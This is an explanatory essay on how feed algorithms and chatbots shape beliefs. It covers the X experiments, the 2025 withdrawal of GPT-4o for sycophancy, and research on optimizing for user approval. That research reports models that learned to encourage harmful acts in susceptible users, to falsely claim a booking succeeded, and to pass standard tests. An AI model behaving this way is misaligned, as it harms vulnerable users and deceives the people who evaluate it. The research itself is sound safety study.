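All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. People who switched it on also engaged more with X. Party loyalty is much harder to change in seven weeks than an opinion about a current prosecution, and neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties' supporters.

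The estimates for switching the algorithmic feed on come from only about 1,200 of the participants, so they are imprecise. The true effect on policy priorities could plausibly be anywhere between 0.7 and 8.7 points. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events gives stronger evidence. It also moved in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. These effects are small, roughly one person in twenty on each question, but seven weeks is a short time and the algorithmic feed is the default.

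### Why switching the algorithm off changed nothing

Removing the algorithm did not move people's views back from the right, which Gauthier and colleagues attribute to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organizations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists they found there.

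Following those new accounts changed what users would see even without the algorithm. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not unfollow anybody, so someone who found a dozen activists through "For you" would still see their posts after moving to the chronological feed.

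This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, although Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups, and the users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more. The contrast in results remained after adjustment for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait they could not measure, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it.

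### The Meta experiments of 2020

In the best-known earlier test, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) found no detectable change in the users' political attitudes or their hostility to the other party, although they spent much less time on the apps and saw a different mix of political content. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources did not detectably change opinions either.

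These results agree with half of the X experiment, although they seem to contradict it. Meta's users already had the algorithm, so the researchers could only remove it, and removing it on X had no effect either. If an algorithm changes people's political opinions by introducing them to accounts that they then follow, a test that begins years later and leaves those accounts in place will miss most of the effect.

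Experiments in which people left Facebook fit this explanation, because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivation during the 2020 election also appeared to reduce support for Trump, though that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

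The Meta findings are equally consistent with an algorithm that never changed anyone's politics. Facebook and Instagram carry less political argument than X, and Americans' opinions may have been unusually firm in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Switching on X's algorithm had an effect on people who had been using a feed without it, but nobody has published the same experiment with Meta's algorithm.

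All these experiments also miss any influence the algorithm has on what people write. Milli and colleagues point out that if ranking rewards outrage, some users will learn to produce more of it, and their posts will also appear in chronological feeds. Both groups in an experiment would see those posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds that differed in many ways. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025, reports a narrower experiment that changed only one kind of post. Its 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For you" feed and sent it to a language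 model to identify posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

For a week, the extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have taken about three years to cool by a similar amount. People who saw more of these posts also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but that effect was gone by the final survey. The researchers ran that survey the day after the experiment ended, so they cannot say how long the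 change in warmth lasted.

This is good evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It is weaker evidence against X's own algorithm, because the researchers designed the reordering. Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in feeling when people switched between X's two real feeds.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that neither treatment measurably changed how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. These results suggest that X could demote hostile posts without losing much business, and that the profit motive therefore does not force it to show people so many of them. However, a one-week study of this size could miss a small loss, and even a small loss might matter to a company that sells advertising.

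### Engagement, the owner or the supply of posts

X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, and there are at least three possible reasons. Conservative posts may have attracted more engagement. Musk, who publicly endorsed Trump a year after the experiment, may have wanted them to do well. Or X may have had a larger supply of lively conservative posts for any algorithm to promote.

Engagement is clearly part of the reason the algorithmic feed tilts to the right. Its posts had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The tilt also predates Musk's ownership, so his politics cannot explain how it began. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already gave priority to right-wing content.

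Ownership still matters because the company chooses the weights, filters and exceptions. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend on the owner's preferences. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that the 2023 code boosted accounts that paid for a subscription. That rule had a commercial purpose, but it would favour whichever political side bought more subscriptions.

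Supply is the hardest of the three to assess. Epstein told 404 Media that Democrats may get more provocative posts because X has more right-wing content overall, or because Democrats engage more with posts they disagree with. The two causes also reinforce each other, since people write more of what the algorithm promotes.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to rank the same posts using different weights and show the results to different users, which would be hard to do well without X's help. On present evidence, engagement ranking applied to X's supply of posts could have produced much of the tilt without political instruction from Musk, though nobody can rule out that he added to it. If engagement ranking caused the tilt, other feeds that use it should also shift opinions, perhaps to the left where left-wing posts get the most replies. If Musk caused it, the danger is one person's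 control over what millions of people read, which could also exist on a network without advertising.

### Whether the users were persuaded

The X experiment supports the view that systems built for engagement can change what people believe. It provides much less evidence about whether the change bypasses reflection. A user who starts following an activist, reads posts about crime all summer and then gives crime a higher priority may have been persuaded in the ordinary way, much as newspaper editors have long influenced which issues their readers worry about.

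A newspaper's readers, however, usually know its politics, and they all see the same front page. Users of a personalized feed have little to compare it with. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74 per cent said they had noticed nothing, although many of them had just spent a week on an altered feed. Susser and colleagues regard hidden influence as a threat to autonomy because people can hardly correct for an influence they have not noticed. But none of these researchers measured whether users became worse at weighing arguments, or whether they would have kept their new opinions after learning how their feed was ranked.

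The algorithm also did not limit people to posts from those who agreed with them. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological ones. This gave Democrats more chances, in principle, to reconsider their views, but their views hardly changed. Research by Epstein and colleagues suggests that when users like them replied to such posts, they often did so to object.

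## GPT-4o in 2025: a chatbot trained towards user approval

X's algorithm chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a company that trains it on users' reactions changes the content itself. In April 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a version of its GPT-4o model, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. OpenAI's two accounts of the mistake show in unusual detail how trying to please users can distort a chatbot's training. In later experiments, flattering advice made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize, and they preferred it to criticism.

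### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it wanted to make ChatGPT's personality feel more intuitive and effective. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and complaints soon followed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

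By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's longer account that Friday, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures that would let outsiders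 check it.

### How ratings shape a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it to give answers that people like. Typically, the developer shows people two answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. It uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores should predict how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

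Chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A))

If people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 0.4 higher. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Unless something else restrains it, the chatbot drifts towards giving answers like A almost every time, even though people chose B 40 per cent of the time.

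A thumbs-up is a cruder signal because the user judges only one answer, but a company can reward a model for it in much the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why such ratings can mislead. People like to have their opinions confirmed. They usually rate an answer before they see its consequences, so someone told that a persistent cough is nothing to worry about may be grateful at the time but regret trusting the answer a month later. They also cannot see everything that a chatbot has done. Williams and colleagues say it is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from this kind of training and how much from the text that models learned from earlier.

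Suppose that Tom asks a chatbot about his plan to spend his savings on a food truck. A candid answer points out that he has not budgeted for permits or a slow winter, while a flattering one praises his courage. The developer's main signal, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, scores the candid answer at 0.80 and the flattering one at 0.50. Tom has a 40 per cent chance of giving the candid answer a thumbs-up and a 90 per cent chance of giving one to the flattering answer. If *w* is the weight on approval, then:

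Reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × chance of a thumbs-up

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer wins once *w* passes 0.375. If two engineers each propose adding 0.2 to the weight, each change will look harmless when tested alone, because the candid answer still wins. With both changes, the flattering answer wins. The numbers are invented and OpenAI's changes were of different kinds, but several changes that each looked good could have combined in roughly this way to produce a bad result.

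### Why the tests looked good

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other people's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just trained the model to earn, so the A/B test could hardly have exposed the fault.

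Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have measured the problem. Its researchers were already studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process either. OpenAI had to decide whether to delay a popular update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

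OpenAI's explanations do not mention revenue, and they don't suggest that anyone there wanted the chatbot to flatter users. Like the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the company took people's immediate reactions as a guide to what they wanted. But its own experts had also warned it, and it gave more weight to users' approval. A company that competes for customers will often be tempted to make that choice.

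The quick withdrawal is only partly reassuring. Users noticed the problem because the flattery was absurd, but they and OpenAI's tests might have missed a chatbot that agreed with users slightly too often.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams and colleagues had already tested what could happen if a developer trained a chatbot on user ratings alone. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, talk to users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly trained it towards answers that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, using about 128,000 opening situations across four kinds of conversation.

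- In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When its attempt to book a ticket failed, it learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

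These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with as few as 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

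This is worse than general flattery in that a company looking at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, their manipulative models often scored about the same as the original. In the experiment where 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Training on paid raters' judgements carries less of this risk, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answers, whereas a user's own messages can show that the user is lonely or easily led.

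Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming success but steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

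All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance which ones would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but is weak evidence of how often it happens in commercial products. OpenAI's update also combined user ratings with other signals, whereas the models in the experiment had nothing to balance the ratings. Still, the result held for larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family. It also requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers, and any popular chatbot could easily have that many.

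### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Companies also use language models to write messages for other people, and can train them on whether those messages succeed. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

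The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the trained model did no better than the original. The last two columns give the share of messages that another AI model, GPT-4o, classified as misleading, meaning misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Misleading before | Misleading after |
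|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In the paper, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, nearly tripling. In one post, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, although the news article gave the number as at least 78. The models became more misleading despite instructions to stay truthful.

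Most of the other changes are small. Llama made about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. The pattern also has exceptions. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more attention, and Qwen's sales pitches became less honest while hardly selling any better. The paper's abstract combines gains and harms from different training runs in its figures for sales and elections, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was.

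In El and Zou's experiment, human participants compared pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama's version over the original in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), which is very unlikely to be chance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that optimizing for an audience's choices can reduce honesty without anyone asking for deception, but much weaker evidence that competition must have this effect.

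### Advice about real quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about users. The researchers first tested 11 language models, which on average endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models on average took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

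These tests used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Chatbots were evidently siding with users too readily even when nobody was complaining about it, so when OpenAI went back to an earlier version, it removed only the extra sycophancy that the update had added.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that took their side or one that criticized them.

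People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25 per cent. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends, by half a point, or 10 per cent. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Their belief that they were right rose by 62 and 43 per cent, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28 and 21 per cent. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. About 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

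Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source more, and in the live chat were 13 per cent more inclined to return with similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI model rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

These experiments had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because participants often took neutral replies as support. According to a 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one live chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the critical chatbot pressing people to apologize, perhaps for things that were not their fault. A good friend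 would probably ask what happened before judging them either way. The experiments also measured what people intended to do straight afterwards, so they do not show whether anyone's relationships got worse.

Even so, this study comes closer to measuring reflection than any of the research on feeds. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which someone in a quarrel needs help to see. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. People can allow for flattery when they recognise it, but these participants thought the advice was impartial. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. The study does not show whether users lose judgement in ordinary conversations.

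### What developers have changed

Defenders of commercial AI can fairly say that the industry corrected itself. OpenAI reversed the update without waiting for a regulator or a court. In its second account of the episode, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over such problems even when user trials look good. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 had reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on questions designed to provoke them. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1.

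Reports on 2026 models are also mostly encouraging. In April, Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) described company tests in which Opus 4.7 did better on sycophancy than earlier Claude models and much better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June, Anthropic judged sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, the opposite fault.

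OpenAI's record since its promise is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it privately. The report does cover emotional reliance, meaning whether a chatbot encourages users to depend on it. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, about 96 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance, compared with 99 per cent for the model it replaced. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable and found no increase in undesirable replies to real users.

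Developers choose their own tests, so scores are hard to compare across companies. Williams and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because a model that flatters only susceptible users can pass a general test. But the improvements are probably real, and they show that a company can train a chatbot to be less sycophantic and still sell it.

Competition can reward candour as well as flattery. Programmers who rely on a chatbot to check code lose money if it praises a mistake, and so do companies that use one to review contracts. These customers have good reason to switch to a more critical product, and Anthropic now publishes comparisons that encourage them to switch. This pressure is weaker in personal matters. Someone who asks whether they were unfair to their sister may never find out that the answer was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the flattering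 answers were better. The market may therefore produce chatbots that point out mistakes in software but flatter users about their personal lives.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and again when it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests suggest that some people strongly wanted a model that others considered sycophantic.

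It is less clear that they wanted the flattery. Many of them valued GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and found its replacement cold. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several had turned to chatbots because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends. Participants described benefits such as immediate help and a listener who did not judge them, but worried about one-sided validation and dependence. Some kept using the chatbots anyway. People in this position may want both comfort and honesty, and accept a product that offers mainly comfort because they have nothing better.

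GPT-4o's sycophancy may also have contributed to the protests. A user who was upset about losing GPT-4o could ask GPT-4o how to save it, and a model that tends to support whatever its user wants would readily help, even without any plan to preserve itself. If sycophantic answers make people more inclined to come back, as Cheng and colleagues found, then part of the demand for them comes from having used them. The same problem is more acute when people become attached to companion characters, which companies design to be missed.

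OpenAI eventually retired the model. It said that only 0.1 per cent of its users still chose GPT-4o each day, although most users had free accounts, which no longer offered it. The company overrode the wishes of some loyal customers, but by then they were few enough that this cost it little money.

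## Conversations with Claude: when users hand over their judgement

The experiments on flattery measured people's responses minutes after arranged conversations, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Severe risks to users' judgement were rare, but users tended to approve of the conversations that worried the researchers. Claude is sold by subscription and carries no advertising, so any harm it does to people's judgement would not be due to advertisers.

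### False beliefs, borrowed values and regretted actions

Sharma and colleagues call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. They distinguish situational disempowerment from gradual disempowerment, in which humanity as a whole loses influence over its institutions.

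The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the land is only scrub, which would distort their beliefs. It might press them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife, which would distort their value judgement. Or the person might have accurate beliefs about the forest and value it, but let the chatbot draft a public comment that misstates their position.

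The definition concerns results rather than abilities. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but own a GPS device have lost a skill without becoming disempowered. The concept is therefore close to what Susser and colleagues call authenticity, with accurate beliefs added. It largely leaves out competency, the ability to think choices through. Someone could ask Claude about every decision for a year, act on good advice each time, and still get worse at deciding alone.

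A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. For beliefs, they looked for Claude confirming implausible claims or stating guesses as facts. For value judgements and actions, they looked for users handing Claude their moral questions or personal decisions. This approach also flags some harmless cases. For example, a man who struggles with words may ask Claude to write to his estranged brother and get a letter that says exactly what he means.

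### How Claude rated its own conversations

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for computer code, which left 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. The researchers then used a method called Clio to group similar conversations and summarize each group, so they could study patterns without seeing anyone's messages.

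In one pattern, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. They sent the messages almost unchanged and came back for the next one. In a related group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and some felt the words were not their own.

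The table combines the rates in the paper with those in Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

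The figures in the last column probably miss some harms, because the researchers could count a harm only if it showed up in the same conversation. Someone who sends a cruel message and regrets it a week later may never tell Claude. The lack of recorded cases of distorted value judgements is especially weak evidence that none occurred, since people who have adopted someone else's values may not notice.

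The risk was highest in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Users in distress were also at greater risk, and roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

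### What the rates can support

Rare events can still be numerous. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day. At the rate for severe distortion of beliefs, 0.076 per cent, the count would be:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

The rate for signs of actual distortion, 0.048 per cent, would give 48,000. Both counts are based on the assumption that other chatbots resemble Claude, and they may not. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4 per cent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026 and 36.6 per cent would use ChatGPT. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for personal advice could well have a higher rate.

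Sharma and colleagues also could not tell how many people are affected or how often, because they examined each conversation separately. Severe cases are almost certainly not spread evenly across users. If they were, a person who had ten conversations a week would have a severe one about every two and a half years. A small number of isolated or distressed people may instead have them every day, in which case the problem would affect fewer people but be much worse for them.

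The rates also depend on a classifier that the researchers checked against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. Its ratings matched that person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is respectable for such a subjective task, but even a small error rate can badly distort the count of something rare. A rate of 0.076 per cent means about 1,140 conversations, or roughly one in a hundred of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated even one in two hundred as severe, nearly half of the reported cases would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule out that error rate. The first filter errs in the other direction, since it discarded about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a test. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the exact figures should be given little weight.

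Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude, while their two co-authors were at outside institutions. A company can decide which questions to ask about its own data, and Anthropic concedes that studies by AI laboratories often answer the laboratories' own questions. It has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, though a general right of access would be better. The findings, however, are unflattering to the company. Business Today (2026) reported that Sharma, who led the study, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure inside Anthropic to set aside what matters most. His departure makes it less likely that he shaded the numbers to please his employer, though it does not make them more accurate.

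### A rise that nobody can yet explain

Anthropic deletes most conversations too soon for comparisons over long periods, so the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

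The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, taking place over months, whereas a new model reaches users at once. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The kind of person who rates conversations may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, people have fewer reasons to complain about bad code, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

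Anthropic says sycophancy declined from one generation of Claude to the next. If so, less flattery did not prevent the rise, perhaps because much of the risk comes from what users ask for. In the worrying conversations, users usually asked Claude to tell them what to do or whether they were in the right, then accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough.

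### What users approved of

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics. Approval was also above average for conversations with signs that someone had adopted a false belief, but well below average for those with signs that someone had acted against their values.

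This difference is the study's most important result for the commercial objection. A company can learn from users' regret that its product has misled them, but someone who still believes in an imaginary plot sees nothing to regret yet, and may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. The evidence is limited because people rated whole conversations, so they may have liked Claude's warmth and merely tolerated its certainty. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply.

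Training Claude directly on these ratings would risk the kind of flattery that OpenAI produced with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, also called a reward model, that is meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches. A preference model that gave higher scores to disempowering replies would have selected them more often as the batches grew.

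The share of disempowering replies barely changed. This is reassuring because it suggests that a company can keep users' preference for such replies from influencing its training. But better answers were often available in the same batches, and the preference model did not consistently choose them. The AI model that graded the replies also sometimes graded answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them. The test covers only one part of how Anthropic trains Claude.

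### The pressure that remains without advertising

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* commits the company to keeping advertisements out of Claude. It argues that even advertisements beside a conversation would give Anthropic a reason to maximize engagement, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic did not rule out changing this policy, and promised only to explain its reasons if it did. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's filing for a share offering still contained no plan to sell advertising.

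Anthropic's growth also comes mostly from corporate customers, who have little interest in whether Claude comforts lonely people. If advertising were the main cause of such harm, Claude should be among the safest popular chatbots. It may be, but nobody has published the same analysis of a chatbot funded by advertising. Sharma and colleagues released their classification instructions so that other companies could repeat the analysis.

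For now, the study shows that users can hand over their judgement without any advertiser to encourage it. A ban on advertising would therefore not remove the problem, which broadens the commercial objection. But the objection is also weakened, because a non-profit or government version might well have the same fault, as with feeds. Anthropic still has a financial reason to encourage dependence, since dependent subscribers are unlikely to cancel. However, there is no evidence that it has sought such dependence, and severe cases appeared in only about one conversation in 2,500.

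### Chatbots that talk people out of false beliefs

Chatbots can also help people think. The best evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued against that evidence over three rounds lasting about eight minutes, while a comparison group discussed something unrelated.

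Belief fell by about 20 per cent. The fall was 17 points larger than in the comparison group in the first experiment and 12 points larger in the second. In the first, 27 per cent of those who had debated the theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the comparison group. The effect had not faded two months later. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of its claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. By Susser and colleagues' definitions, this was persuasion rather than manipulation.

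Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. *Just the facts* reports a test of eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The effect survived most of the changes. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to a very old form of prejudice. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried it within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points each time, and a plain list of facts reduced it less. When little was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, the chatbot relied more on urging caution and asking what evidence would change the person's mind. Effects on beliefs about later events were mixed.

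In all these studies the researchers told the chatbot which side to take. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had the chatbot argue for it with half of them and against it with the rest. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as persuasive in both directions. People were therefore responding to what looked like evidence, whether or not it was true.

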